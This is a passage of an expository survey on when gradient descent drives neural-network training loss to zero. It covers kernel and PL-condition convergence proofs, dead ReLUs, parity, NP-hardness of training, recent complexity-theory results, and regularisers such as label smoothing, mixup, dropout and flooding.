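everywhere in the region. With very small steps dL/dt = −‖∇L‖², so the loss decays at least as fast as e^(−μt). For squared loss, ‖∇L‖² = r · Hr, which is at least 2λL when λ is the smallest eigenvalue of H. A positive lower bound on λ is therefore enough, even if the rest of the kernel changes considerably.

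The condition also limits how far training travels. Since ‖∇L‖ ≥ √(μL), the square root of the loss falls by at least √μ/2 for each unit of distance. The whole path is therefore no longer than

2√(L(0)/μ).

If the condition holds in a ball of this radius around the starting point, the ball must contain a solution, so a separate argument that the network has the capacity to fit the data is unnecessary. Liu and colleagues prove the same kind of result for gradient descent with finite steps and for stochastic gradient descent, with a radius of order 1/μ.

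The condition has to hold throughout the ball. In the two-weight network, ‖∇L‖² = 2(a² + b²)L, so the only point where the condition must fail is (0, 0), which is where training from (1, −1) ends. Liu and colleagues argue by counting parameters that such points are rare in larger systems. The set where H has a zero eigenvalue typically has P − n + 1 fewer dimensions than the parameter space. If P is below n, the smallest eigenvalue of H is zero everywhere. With K outputs, nK replaces n in this count. For the CIFAR-10 training set, nK is 500,000, and all the networks that Zhang and colleagues tested on random labels had more than a million weights.

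This approach also applies when the kernel is not constant. In wide networks with a linear output layer, the second derivatives of the outputs are of order 1/√m, which keeps the kernel stable. Adding a nonlinear function at the output can make the kernel change substantially during training. Liu and colleagues show that the smallest eigenvalue still stays positive if the added function has a bounded inverse derivative.

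### Deep networks

Allen-Zhu and colleagues proved that gradient descent converges for ReLU networks of any depth. If the inputs have length 1 and are at least δ apart, a width polynomial in n, 1/δ and the depth is enough. The squared loss then falls below ε in a number of steps polynomial in the same quantities, which grows only like log(1/ε). With cross-entropy, gradient descent reaches zero training error in a polynomial number of steps. The results extend to convolutional networks and to residual networks, which add a layer's input to its output.

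In a deep network, signals could grow or shrink exponentially from layer to layer, and two inputs could become harder to tell apart. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that neither happens at random initialisation, where the feature vectors keep a length of about 1 and the distances between them stay at least proportional to δ. Small changes to the weights preserve enough of this structure for the squared gradient to remain at least proportional to the loss. They also show that the kinks of the ReLU, which prevent the usual smoothness arguments, matter less as the width grows.

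The convergence results also cover stochastic gradient descent, which normally slows down near a minimum because different minibatches give different gradients. But when the network fits the data exactly, every residual is zero, so the gradient on every batch is also zero. The sampling noise therefore vanishes along with the loss, and the number of steps needed to reach loss ε still grows only like log(1/ε).

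### Why cross-entropy needs another argument

Gradient descent needs to move the weights of a wide network only a short distance to reach zero squared loss. Cross-entropy approaches zero only as the weights move infinitely far, so no fixed neighbourhood of the starting point contains the whole path.

In the network with m linear units, H² − 4f²/m stays constant during training for every differentiable loss. With 100 units and a starting output of zero, fitting the target 1 raises H from 2 to 2.01. Reducing the two-class cross-entropy to one millionth requires an output of 13.8, which raises H to 3.4. At any width, H grows without limit as the cross-entropy approaches zero.

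Kernel proofs for cross-entropy usually show only that the loss reaches a fixed positive value ε. Chatterji and colleagues explain that a wider network's weights move a shorter distance to reach a given loss, so these proofs require a larger network for each smaller ε. A loss below (log 2)/n is enough to guarantee zero training error, but these proofs do not show that the loss of a fixed network goes to zero.

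### From a small loss to zero

Chatterji and colleagues close this gap in two stages, for two classes and a smoothed version of the ReLU. Their first theorem makes no assumption about width. If a network with D hidden layers starts with a training loss below

1/n^(1 + 24D),

then gradient descent with a small enough constant step size sends the loss to zero at a rate of at least 1/t. The smoothing must also be fine enough.

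The idea is clearest for ordinary ReLU units without biases. Multiplying all the weights V by c multiplies the output f by c^(D + 1), so the slope of f in the direction of V is (D + 1)f. If the loss ℓ on a correctly classified example is small, the absolute value of the output is about log(1/ℓ) and the slope of the loss with respect to the output is about ℓ in size. Growing the weights along their present direction therefore reduces the loss, and the gradient must have a length of at least about

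(D + 1) ℓ log(1/ℓ) / ‖V‖.

The proof gives the same bound for the whole training set and the smoothed units, with D + ¾ in place of D + 1. It then shows that the weights grow slowly enough, relative to log(1/ℓ), for this gradient to keep reducing the loss. Lyu and Li had earlier used the alignment between weights and gradient in their theorem on margins, under stronger assumptions about the activation.

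The theorem assumes that training starts at a very low loss. For 100 examples and one hidden layer, the loss must be below 10⁻⁵⁰, which requires an output of size 110 or more on every example. An ordinary ReLU network that already classifies every example correctly can meet this condition by scaling up its weights, though this is only approximately true when the ReLU is smoothed. The theorem is therefore mainly about what happens after the network reaches zero training error. It shows that the loss cannot then get stuck at a positive value, even in a narrow network.

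### Getting to the small loss

The second theorem supplies a start from random weights. It assumes that the gradient features ∇f(x_i), computed at initialisation, are linearly separable with a margin. Specifically, there is a direction W* of length 1 such that

y_i ∇f(x_i) · W* ≥ √p γ

for every example, where p is the width and the labels y_i are +1 or −1. The factor √p matches the typical size of the gradients. A width of order 1/γ², times a polynomial in the depth and log n, is then enough for gradient descent to bring the loss below the threshold of the first theorem. During this stage the weights stay close to their starting point, so a kernel argument applies. Afterwards the first theorem takes over and the weights can grow without limit.

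The theorem's bound on the number of steps in the first stage is of order n^(2 + 24D), ignoring smaller factors. For 100 examples and one hidden layer, that is 10⁵² steps, so the theorem establishes convergence but gives no useful estimate of training time.

Gradient descent can start much faster on structured data. *When Does Gradient Descent with Logistic Loss Find Interpolating Two-Layer Networks?* (Chatterji, Long and Bartlett, 2021) considers examples in four tight clusters of similar size, two for each class, with opposite classes well separated. Each hidden unit is initially active on about half of the examples. For every example, the first gradient step improves enough units to outweigh the others, whose effects largely cancel. This step brings the loss below the threshold for the paper's two-layer version of the first theorem. A width that grows only like a power of log n and the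 logarithm of the input dimension is sufficient.

### How far the required width has fallen

*Generalization and Stability of Interpolating Neural Networks with Minimal Width* (Taheri and Thrampoulidis, 2023) also obtains a logarithmic dependence, for two-layer networks with smooth activations. It shows that the magnitude of the loss's most negative curvature is at most proportional to the loss divided by √m, where m is the width, so the loss surface becomes more nearly convex as the network widens and as the loss falls. If the gradient features have a fixed margin, a width of order (log T)⁴ gives a loss of order 1/T after T steps, up to logarithmic factors. The training error is zero once the loss is below (log 2)/n, where n is the number of training examples, and reaching that loss takes a number of steps roughly proportional to n.

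| Result | Loss | Network | Width |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | Squared | Two layers, ReLU | n⁶/λ₀⁴ |
| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | Squared and others | Any depth, ReLU | Large polynomial in n, depth and 1/δ |
| Chatterji and colleagues | Cross-entropy | Any depth, smoothed ReLU | Polynomial in depth and log n, divided by γ² |
| Taheri and Thrampoulidis | Cross-entropy | Two layers, smooth | (log T)⁴ at a fixed margin |

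For 50,000 examples, n⁶ alone is 1.6 × 10²⁸. The fourth power of a logarithm is far smaller, but it can still be large. For inputs of length at most 1 and an activation whose second derivative is at most 1, the general theorem of Taheri and Thrampoulidis requires a width of at least 324 times the fourth power of the distance to a good solution. If this distance is log 50,000, the required width is 4.4 million.

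The results in the table also make different assumptions. The first two hold for arbitrary labels, while the last two require a margin γ, which depends on the labels. In the two-input example, the best margin in the gradient features is 0.97 for equal labels and 0.22 for opposite ones, so a width proportional to 1/γ² is 19 times as large for opposite labels.

With n random labels, the margin γ must shrink at least as fast as 1/√n. Rescale the vectors y_i ∇f(x_i) to a typical length of 1. A unit vector that has an inner product of at least γ with each of them also has an inner product of at least γ with their average, so γ is at most the length of that average. The random signs make the vectors largely cancel, so this length falls like 1/√n, and the factor 1/γ² grows at least in proportion to n. The logarithmic widths therefore apply to labels that follow a pattern in the gradient features,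 not to the random labels that networks also fit in practice.

### What the proofs leave out

In the kernel proofs, training hardly changes the network's features. In the theorem of Du and colleagues, each hidden unit's weight vector moves by an amount proportional to 1/√m, and most units stay active on the same inputs as before training. Zhao concludes that such theorems may explain convergence at large width without explaining how networks learn features. In the first theorem of Chatterji and colleagues, the weights can move arbitrarily far, but only after the loss is already tiny.

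The proofs also assume much smaller steps than practitioners use. The proof by Du and colleagues requires a step size of order λ₀/n². For their kernel λ₀ is at most ½, so with 50,000 examples and ignoring constants, the step size is at most 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ for the summed loss, or 10⁻⁵ for the average loss. The number of steps guaranteed to reduce the loss by a factor of e is then at least 2 × 10¹⁰. These proofs don't cover steps large enough to make the loss oscillate. Allen-Zhu and colleagues do cover minibatches, but again with very small steps.

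Ordinary networks are also much narrower. The fully connected networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 had only 512 units per hidden layer. Allen-Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that their polynomials are too large for practical use, and attribute most of the excess to a worst-case treatment of the ReLU's kinks.

Measurements of two-dimensional slices of the loss surface suggest that its useful property extends beyond the region covered by the proof. The slices were taken along the path of stochastic gradient descent for standard convolutional and residual networks on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The weights moved farther than the theory allows, but the gradient remained large enough, and following it still reduced the loss. The slices cannot rule out problems in other directions.

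Liu and colleagues propose a weaker condition for models with about as many equations as parameters, where an exact fit may not exist. It requires the gradient to be large only while the loss is above some threshold. Gradient descent then quickly reduces the loss to that threshold, and the early part of training looks the same whether or not zero loss is possible.

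## When training stops short of a fit that exists

Gradient descent can end at a positive loss even when other weights of the same network would fit every example. This can happen in a network with only two hidden units, and the convergence proofs for wide networks rule it out only above a certain width.

### Local minima with two hidden units

Suppose a network computes f(x) = max(w₁x, 0) + max(w₂x, 0) and should output 2 at x = 1 and 1 at x = −1. A unit with a positive weight is active only at x = 1, and a unit with a negative weight only at x = −1, so an exact fit needs one of each, for example (w₁, w₂) = (2, −1). If gradient descent takes very small steps on the loss L = ½ Σ r_i², where r_i is again the residual, whether it reaches an exact fit depends on the signs of the initial weights.

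| Starting weights | Final weights | f(1) | f(−1) | Final loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, −0.4) | (2, −1) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (0.2, 0.4) | (0.9, 1.1) | 2 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (−0.2, −0.4) | (−0.4, −0.6) | 0 | 1 | 2 |

In the last row neither unit responds to x = 1, so that example contributes a loss of 2 and no gradient. No small change to the final weights lowers the loss, so they are a local minimum. If the starting weights are small and have random signs, half of all starts end in a bad minimum because the two units' signs agree. With m units the probability that all the signs agree is 2^(1−m), or about 0.2% for ten units.

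### Neurons that never switch on

A ReLU unit can also be inactive on every training example. Its output is then zero on all of them, and the gradients with respect to its incoming and outgoing weights are also zero.

The single unit f(x) = max(wx, 0) fits the targets 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2 when w = 1. For positive w, the gradient of L is 5(w − 1). For negative w, the gradient is zero and the loss stays at 2.5, so gradient descent starting at w = −0.5 never changes w.

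Training can also push a working unit into the flat region. With a step size of 0.35, a unit that starts at w = 3 jumps to 3 − 0.35 × 10 = −0.5 and stays there. This step size is small enough that training would converge without the ReLU, because each step would multiply w − 1 by −0.75. With the ReLU, training still converges from any start between 0 and 7/3.

### Why inactive neurons can rule out the lowest loss

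Inactive neurons matter only when the rest of the network can't fit the data without them. In *Non-convergence to global minimizers in data driven supervised deep learning*, Do, Hannibal and Jentzen (2025) proved a theorem about this effect for ReLU networks of any depth with squared loss. Along a sequence of growing networks with random initial weights, the probability that the training loss reaches or approaches its lowest possible value tends to zero. The theorem covers stochastic gradient descent, Adam and seven other common optimisers, with any schedule of step sizes.

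In their definition, a neuron in the first hidden layer is inactive if its input to the ReLU is negative everywhere in a cube that contains the data. None of the optimisers changes the weights or bias of such a neuron. For a single input between 0 and 1, with a standard normal weight w and bias b, the neuron is inactive when b and w + b are both negative, which has probability 3/8. The probability that at least three neurons are inactive is then 79% in a layer of ten and 99.3% in a layer of twenty.

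The number three matters because three ReLUs can correct the output on one example without affecting the others. Project the inputs onto a line so that their positions z_i are all different. The function

max(z − z_i + h, 0) − 2 max(z − z_i, 0) + max(z − z_i − h, 0)

is a small tent of height h centred on z_i, and for small enough h it is zero at every other training example. Now suppose a network with one hidden layer has three inactive neurons and a mean squared error E > 0 on n examples. At least one example has a squared error of E or more. Using the three idle neurons to remove that error lowers the mean to at most (1 − 1/n)E. The lowest loss with three inactive neurons is therefore strictly above the lowest loss of the whole architecture, as long as the latter is positive. Do and colleagues prove the strict inequality for deep networks as well.

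The theorem assumes that the lowest possible loss is positive, with probability tending to one as the networks grow. It also assumes that all training inputs are distinct, which rules out conflicting labels for the same input. The lowest possible loss can then be positive only if the network is too small to fit its data. An exact fit exists once the first hidden layer has as many units as there are examples, so the number of examples must also grow as the networks get wider for the first assumption to hold.

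The theorem therefore does not apply to networks that can interpolate, so it does not contradict the proofs that gradient descent reaches zero loss in very wide networks. Those networks may also contain inactive neurons, but the remaining neurons can fit the data. Do and colleagues stress that training that misses the lowest loss may still come close to it, and the tent argument guarantees only a gap of one part in n.

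For high-dimensional inputs, the theorem may also take effect only at impractically large widths. With 3,072 pixel values between 0 and 1 and standard normal weights and biases, the probability that a given neuron is inactive on the whole cube of possible inputs is below 10⁻⁸⁰⁰. Neurons in an image network can still be inactive on every actual photograph, since photographs fill only a small part of the cube, but the proof does not count neurons that are active elsewhere in the cube.

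### How depth can remove the gradient

In Chen and Moore (2025), *Zero Loss Guarantees and Explicit Minimizers for Generic Overparametrized Deep Learning Networks*, the network certainly has enough capacity, and the difficulty comes from depth. The inputs have more dimensions than there are examples, and every hidden layer is as wide as the input. If the input vectors are linearly independent, linear regression already fits any targets. The construction turns this solution into a deep one by working backwards from the output:

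1. Choose the last layer's weights and bias so that the features it needs lie in a region where the activation function is invertible. For ReLU, this means making them all positive.
2. Invert the activation to find what the previous layer must produce, and repeat down to the first hidden layer.
3. Solve one linear regression from the inputs to the values required there.

The result is an exact fit without any training. Chen and Moore acknowledge that the method is an elaborate way to do linear regression. The condition on dimensions is strict, since it would allow at most 3,071 images of the size used in CIFAR-10.

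Whether gradient descent finds such a fit depends on the training Jacobian D, whose row i is the gradient of the output on example i. The neural tangent kernel is H = DDᵀ, so its smallest eigenvalue is positive exactly when D has rank n, the number of examples. If the rank is lower, the loss gradient is zero for some nonzero residuals, so training can stop at a positive loss.

Depth creates more places where the rank falls. A linear model with one weight, f = wx, has derivative x, which is nonzero whenever x ≠ 0. With two layers, f = w₁w₂x, both derivatives are zero at (0, 0), the saddle point where the two-weight network got stuck earlier. With L layers, all the derivatives are zero whenever any two weights are zero, and there are L(L − 1)/2 such pairs. Derivatives can also be very small without being zero. If ten weights all equal 0.5, each derivative is 0.5⁹x, or about 0.002x.

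In these linear examples the bad points form thin sets, and Chen and Moore note that gradient descent with finite steps will almost surely jump over such sets. With ReLU layers, the bad points can fill a whole region of weights, which small steps do not escape. If every unit in some layer is inactive on all the data, that layer and the ones before it receive no gradient, so only the later layers can change. The network then gives the same output for every input, and further training cannot make its outputs differ.

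In very narrow, very deep networks this outcome is almost certain. A layer with two units that receives two non-negative inputs has six weights and biases. If their signs are random, all six start negative with probability 1/64, and both units are then inactive on every input. With 300 such layers, the probability that at least one is inactive is 99%. This is much rarer in wider layers. Chen and Moore also prove that D has full rank when the input vectors are linearly independent, the later weight matrices have full rank and the activation always has a nonzero slope. They leave open how often training meets the exceptions.

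### Parity and gradients without a signal

Some labels give gradient descent almost no useful signal, even when every neuron is active. Parity functions are an example. The inputs are all 2^d strings of d bits, and S is a set of k positions. The label y_S is +1 if the bits in S contain an even number of ones and −1 otherwise. The label depends only on the number of ones in S, which has k + 1 possible values, so a network with k + 1 hidden ReLU units can fit all the labels by the construction that gives each value its own threshold.

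The gradient of half the mean squared error is

average of f∇f − average of y_S∇f,

where both averages run over all the inputs. Only the second term depends on S. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so the average of their product is zero. The 2^d parities therefore form an orthonormal basis, and the squared lengths of the second term, added up over all possible S, equal the average of ‖∇f‖². Call this average G². For a typical S, the part of the gradient that depends on the labels has a length of only

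G/2^(d/2).

For 50 bits, this is 3 × 10⁻⁸ times G, smaller than the rounding error of 32-bit arithmetic. For almost every S, training then proceeds as if all the targets were zero, so the network learns to output zero and its mean squared error stays near 1.

Short parities are easier to learn. There are only 19,600 sets of three positions among 50, so by the same argument the typical signal can be as large as 0.7% of G. On a random sample of n examples, the label term also has a random part of order G/√n, which helps the network memorise the sample's labels. A wide enough network can therefore reach zero training loss on a small sample of a long parity without learning anything about S. Zero training loss becomes hard to reach when the sample is too large for the network to memorise and the only available fit is the parity itself.

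The training method causes this failure, because Gaussian elimination can find the unknown set S quickly, usually from slightly more than d random examples. Each example gives one linear equation modulo 2 for S, and Gaussian elimination solves these equations. It fails when some labels are wrong, and researchers believe that learning even sparse parities from noisy labels is intractable. Goel, Klivans and colleagues (2020) report in *Tight Hardness Results for Training Depth-2 ReLU Networks* that, according to earlier work, an efficient way to learn a single ReLU with unbounded inputs to the unit would solve that problem.

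### Networks that lose the ability to learn

Starting weights are usually random, but a network that has already learned one task starts the next with the weights it learned on the first. Suppose the unit with w = 3 reached that weight by learning the targets 3 at x = 1 and 6 at x = 2, starting from w = 0.5 with a step size of 0.35. If the targets then change to 1 and 2, the next step moves w to −0.5 and the unit is dead. A fresh unit starting at w = 0.5 learns the second task without difficulty.

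Researchers call this decline loss of plasticity. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* (2025) distinguishes it from catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses what it learned before. In the best-known experiment, Dohare and colleagues trained networks to tell pairs of ImageNet classes apart, one pair per task, keeping the hidden weights from one task to the next. Accuracy fell from 89% on an early task to 77% on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear classifier.

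Those accuracies were measured on images outside the training set, so they do not show how much of the decline was a failure to fit the training data. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (2026) separates losing the ability to train from losing the ability to generalise, and only the first directly concerns training loss. *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?* (2026) defines plasticity as the ability to improve on a new target distribution within a fixed training budget, so a network that lacks plasticity by this definition might still fit the data if trained for longer.

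Dead neurons are only one suspected cause. *FIRE* (2026) lists other warning signs, including growing weights, shifts in the inputs to the activation functions and a falling rank of the features. *Barriers for Learning in an Evolving World* proposes that early tasks drive the weights onto a surface where the gradients of later tasks point only along the surface, so training continues but can reach only a restricted set of networks.

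Most remedies restore some of the randomness of a new network. Dohare and colleagues continually reinitialised a small number of little-used units. Other methods shrink all the weights and add noise, or penalise weights that move far from their initial values. *FIRE* is a reinitialisation method designed to restore plasticity while keeping as much earlier learning as possible. Another approach is to change the data instead of the network. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* found that loss of plasticity is less severe when tasks change gradually, and that blending one task into the next helps even when the original change is abrupt.

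### What is NP-hard about training

Gradient descent might fail where a better algorithm would succeed, as it does on parity. For small networks, hardness results from complexity theory apply to every algorithm. The standard problem is to decide, given n examples, k hidden ReLU units and a target loss, whether some weights reach that loss. If this problem is NP-hard, no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP.

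The answer depends on whether an exact fit exists:

- With one ReLU and no bias, finding an exact fit is easy. Each positive target y requires w · x = y and each zero target requires w · x ≤ 0, which makes the problem a linear program. A linear program finds w = 1 at once in the two-example case where gradient descent got stuck.
- With one ReLU and no exact fit, minimising the squared loss is NP-hard. Goel and colleagues prove that even approximating the minimum within a large factor is NP-hard.
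- With any fixed number of ReLUs from two upwards, they prove that finding the weights is NP-hard even when the data come from a network of exactly that size.

These results use inputs with many dimensions. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, proved that training is NP-hard even with two-dimensional inputs and a target loss of zero. Their proof translates a logic puzzle into a data set. Its main component is a stripe in the plane, which four ReLUs can produce, where the function rises from 0 to 1, stays there and falls back to 0. They place 35 data points so that there are exactly three directions in which a stripe can fit them all. The choice of direction encodes a choice in the puzzle, and several linked copies of this arrangement have an exact fit only if the puzzle has a solution.

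These results apply to networks with fewer hidden units than examples. When k ≥ n and no labels conflict, the triangular system described earlier gives an exact fit in polynomial time. The proofs use specially constructed data, so they do not show that small networks are hard to train on photographs. If a small error is acceptable and the inputs and weights are bounded, an algorithm by Goel and colleagues comes within ε of the lowest loss in time 2^(O(k⁵/ε²)) times a polynomial in the size of the data. For fixed k and ε, this running time is polynomial.

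Other versions of the problem are probably even harder. *Why ReLU?* (2026) cites the known result that, with weights of unlimited precision, training some networks with one hidden layer is as hard as deciding whether a general system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. It also proves that training deep networks with polynomial activations is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of any NP problem.

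### Running-time bounds after October 2026

NP-hardness rules out polynomial-time training but does not determine how slow training must be. More precise bounds often rely on the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true when each of its clauses contains three variables or their negations. ETH states that for some c > 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on formulas with n variables.

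ETH is false. In October 2026, OpenAI published an algorithm that, apart from a polynomial factor, takes time

2^(O(n log log n / √(log n))),

as Lance Fortnow reports on the blog Computational Complexity, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives a second refutation. The exponent eventually falls below cn for every positive c.

As a result, several lower bounds for ReLU training are no longer supported. In the table, d is the input dimension, g is any function that does not depend on n, and o(d) is an exponent that grows more slowly than d.

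| What the bound excludes | Assumption | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Polynomial time for an exact fit with two or more ReLUs | P ≠ NP | Stands |
| Time g(d) times a fixed power of n for an exact fit with four ReLUs | FPT ≠ W[1] | Stands |
| Time g(d)·n^(o(d)) for one ReLU, or for an exact fit with four | ETH | Assumption false |
| Time 2^(o(1/ε)) for two or more ReLUs when a fit exists | Gap-ETH | Assumption false |
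| Time 2^(o(1/ε²)) for one ReLU | Hardness of dense subgraphs | Assumption false |

The n^(o(d)) bound for one ReLU comes from *The Computational Complexity of ReLU Network Training Parameterized by Data Dimensionality* (2021), and Froese and Hertrich extended it to exact fits. Goel and colleagues proved the last two bounds, which omit factors polynomial in the size of the data. Gap-ETH is the hypothesis that it takes exponential time even to distinguish satisfiable formulas from those in which every assignment violates at least a fixed share of the clauses. Any algorithm that decides satisfiability can also distinguish these two cases, so if ETH is false, Gap-ETH is false too. *Finding Hypercliques Faster Than Brute Force* (2026) notes that the new algorithms can even find the largest number of clauses that can be satisfied at once in subexponential time, if the number of clauses is proportional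 to n.

The new 3-SAT algorithms refute the dense-subgraph hypothesis. The hypothesis states that, for graphs with N vertices and a bounded number of edges at each, approximating the largest number of edges among κ chosen vertices takes exponential time. A circuit of size proportional to N can count the chosen vertices and the edges between them, so a 3-SAT formula with a number of variables proportional to N can express whether some choice of κ vertices has at least ℓ edges. The algorithms solve this formula exactly in subexponential time.

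A bound may still be true even if its assumption is false, and weaker or different assumptions may restore some of these bounds. FPT ≠ W[1] is the assumption that no algorithm finds k mutually connected vertices in a graph of n vertices in time g(k) times a fixed power of n. Molter (2026), in *Running-Time Lower Bounds under FPT ≠ W[1]*, considers it still plausible and describes a newer hypothesis about such groups of vertices on a k × k grid. If that hypothesis holds, no algorithm solves the general problem in time g(k)·n^(o(k)). Froese and Hertrich cite this same limit as a consequence of ETH, so the newer hypothesis could support the n^(o(d)) bounds again.

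Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, return to a 1990 hypothesis that 3-SAT cannot be solved in time 2^(n^(1−c)) for any constant c > 0. From it they recover many old bounds with slightly smaller exponents, including the hardness of telling satisfiable formulas from those far from satisfiable. Goel and colleagues' proof uses an ε of order 1/n, so their bound for two or more ReLUs should still exclude time 2^((1/ε)^(1−c)).

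The refutation does not make any network faster to train. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store.

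## Training settings that keep the loss above zero

Most image networks use training settings that improve accuracy on new examples but keep the training loss above zero, even when the network and optimiser could otherwise reach it. Some settings change the targets, which raises the lowest possible loss. Others limit the weights, add noise or stop training early. In most cases the network can still classify every training example correctly.

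### Label smoothing

Label smoothing mixes each label with the uniform distribution over the classes. With strength 0.1 and ten classes, the target is 0.91 for the correct class and 0.01 for each of the others. The entropy of this target is the loss floor:

−0.91 log 0.91 − 9 × 0.01 log 0.01 = 0.50 nats.

The network reaches its minimum loss when the correct logit exceeds every other logit by log 91, or about 4.5. Its training error is then zero. With 1,000 classes, the minimum loss is 1.01 nats and the required logit gap is 9.1.

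With label smoothing, widening the gaps between logits beyond the optimum raises the loss, so the weights no longer have to grow without limit to minimize it. *Cross Entropy versus Label Smoothing* (2024) reports that training also converges faster than with plain cross-entropy. In the ten-class case, a misclassified example has a loss at least 0.58 nats above the floor, because the lowest-loss mistake gives the correct class and one wrong class a probability of 0.46 each. A mean training loss within 0.58/n of the floor, where n is the number of training examples, therefore guarantees zero training error.

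Reaching the floor exactly requires more than ordinary linear separability. All the wrong classes must have equal logits, so each class must be separable from all the others by a linear function of the features, as with squared loss. No linear head reaches the floor for the three points on a line with one class each.

### Mixup

Mixup trains on blends of two random training examples. It draws a number λ between 0 and 1 and blends both the inputs and the labels in the proportions λ and 1 − λ. If the two labels differ, the entropy of the blended target is −λ log λ − (1 − λ) log(1 − λ), which averages ½ when λ is uniform. With K equally common classes, two random examples have different labels with probability (K − 1)/K. The loss is therefore at least

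(K − 1)/(2K),

or 0.45 for ten classes, as Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Over-training with Mixup May Hurt Generalization*, prove. Many recipes draw λ from a Beta(α, α) distribution, which is uniform at α = 1 and favours values near 0 and 1 when α is smaller. For a large number of classes, the bound is about 0.50 at α = 1, 0.47 at α = 0.8 and 0.23 at α = 0.2.

The floor is higher than this bound if different pairs produce the same blend with different targets. Suppose the points 0, 1 and 2 have labels A, B and A, and λ is uniform. Blends of the two outer points always have label A, even when they land next to the middle point. Blends labeled almost purely B are only twice as common there as these A blends, so the best prediction near the middle point gives B a probability of 2/3. The floor rises from 0.22 to 0.36. The three original points can still be classified correctly, but mixup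 does not guarantee this in general. *Towards Understanding the Data Dependency of Mixup-style Training* (2021) describes a case in which mixup fails, and conditions under which it also minimizes the loss on the original data.

Liu, Wang and colleagues also trained a residual network on CIFAR-10 for up to 1,600 passes. With mixup, the training loss kept falling, but test accuracy began to decline after about 200 passes. This decline did not occur without mixup. They attribute it to the network learning the clean pattern first and later fitting blends with misleading targets, such as a blend of two classes that resembles a third. Their supporting theory covers a simpler regression model. For each value of λ, the 50,000 images give 2.5 billion ordered pairs, so getting close to the lowest possible mixup loss is a much larger task than fitting the original images.

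### Weight decay

Weight decay leaves the loss floor unchanged but makes large weights costly, so the best compromise has a positive training loss. For one logistic example with penalty μw²/2, the objective is

log(1 + e^(−w)) + μw²/2,

and its minimum lies where 1/(1 + e^w) = μw.

| Penalty μ | Best weight w | Training loss without the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.63 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 3.36 | 0.034 |
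| 0.001 | 5.25 | 0.0053 |
| 0.0001 | 7.23 | 0.00072 |

The example is correctly classified in every row. For small μ the loss is close to μw, so it shrinks almost in proportion to the penalty.

The same compromise affects squared loss. If the two-weight network with output abx has the loss ½(ab − 1)² and the penalty μ(a² + b²)/2, the best product ab is 1 − μ for μ below 1, which leaves a loss of μ²/2. Once μ reaches 1, the best weights are both zero, so the network outputs zero for every input. Even a moderate penalty can cause training errors when classifying an example correctly requires large weights. Fitting random labels often requires them, as AlexNet's failure to fit such labels with weight decay suggests.

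### Augmentation and dropout

Data augmentation changes each image at random each time the network trains on it. A common choice for CIFAR-10 pads the image by four pixels on each side, cuts out a square of the original size and flips it half the time. This gives 81 × 2 = 162 versions of each image, or 8.1 million across the training set. The floor on the loss stays at zero unless two images with different labels produce the same version, but the network has much more to fit. Even so, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* describes a network that makes no errors on the training data when trained with random crops and a penalty on the weights.

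Stronger augmentation usually raises the training loss. Chou (2026), in *You May Be Running the Wrong Inception Crop*, compared two software libraries' versions of a standard random crop for ImageNet. One version draws small crops more often, and it gave a consistently higher training loss in an otherwise identical run of 90 passes through the training data. A small crop may miss the labeled object, and the network can then fit the label only by memorising the background. Across 522 vision transformers, the best minimum crop size fell from at least 25% of the image area with 30 passes to at most 5% with 300. Chou tentatively suggests that stronger augmentation delays memorisation, which matters more in longer training.

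Augmentation with Gaussian noise can raise the floor for models of limited flexibility. For linear regression it is equivalent to a squared penalty on the weights, a classical result that *The good, the bad and the ugly sides of data augmentation* (2022) uses. If a model wx has to output 1 at x = 1 and the input noise has standard deviation σ, the expected squared loss is

(1 − w)² + σ²w².

At σ = 0.5 the best weight is 0.8. With that weight, the loss is 0.20 on noisy inputs but only 0.04 on the clean input.

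Dropout also keeps the training loss above zero, by randomly switching off hidden units. Suppose that m units contribute equally to an output whose target is 1, and that training switches off each unit with probability ½ and doubles the rest. If the average output is w, the expected squared loss is (1 − w)² + w²/m. Its minimum is 1/(m + 1), which is 0.5 for one unit and 0.002 for 512. With dropout switched off, the loss of the 512-unit model is 0.000004. Wide networks can therefore classify every training example correctly despite dropout.

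### Early stopping and flooding

Early stopping ends training when performance on validation examples stops improving. It does not change the floor on the loss, and it can end training before or after the training error reaches zero. In the earlier example with one weight and no penalty, stopping at t = 100 leaves a loss of 0.0103 and no errors. When some labels are wrong, the best stopping point often comes before the network has fitted those labels.

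Flooding holds the loss at a chosen level b. Ishida and colleagues (2020), in *Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?*, replace the loss L of each batch with

|L − b| + b.

Flooding keeps the training loss near a chosen level b. Above b, training proceeds as usual. Below b, the gradient changes sign and the next step raises the loss. "Do We Need Zero Training Loss After Achieving Zero Training Error?" reports that this improved test performance, and that training accuracy was often still 100% at the value of b that worked best on validation data. The paper predicts that the continued movement will carry the weights towards flat regions of the loss surface. A short calculation supports this when two consecutive steps use the same batch. A step of size η down the gradient followed by one up moves the weights by about −(η²/2)∇‖∇L‖², which reduces the size of the gradient.

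If every example has the same loss, a flood level of 0.03 corresponds to a probability of 0.97 for the correct class. But if losses vary, the same average over 50,000 examples allows as many as 2,164 mistakes. Flooding can even make these mistakes harder to correct. If one misclassified example in a batch of 100 has a loss of 2 and the rest have a loss of 0.001, the average is 0.021. This is below the flood level, so the next step raises the average, and it may also raise the loss on the misclassified example.

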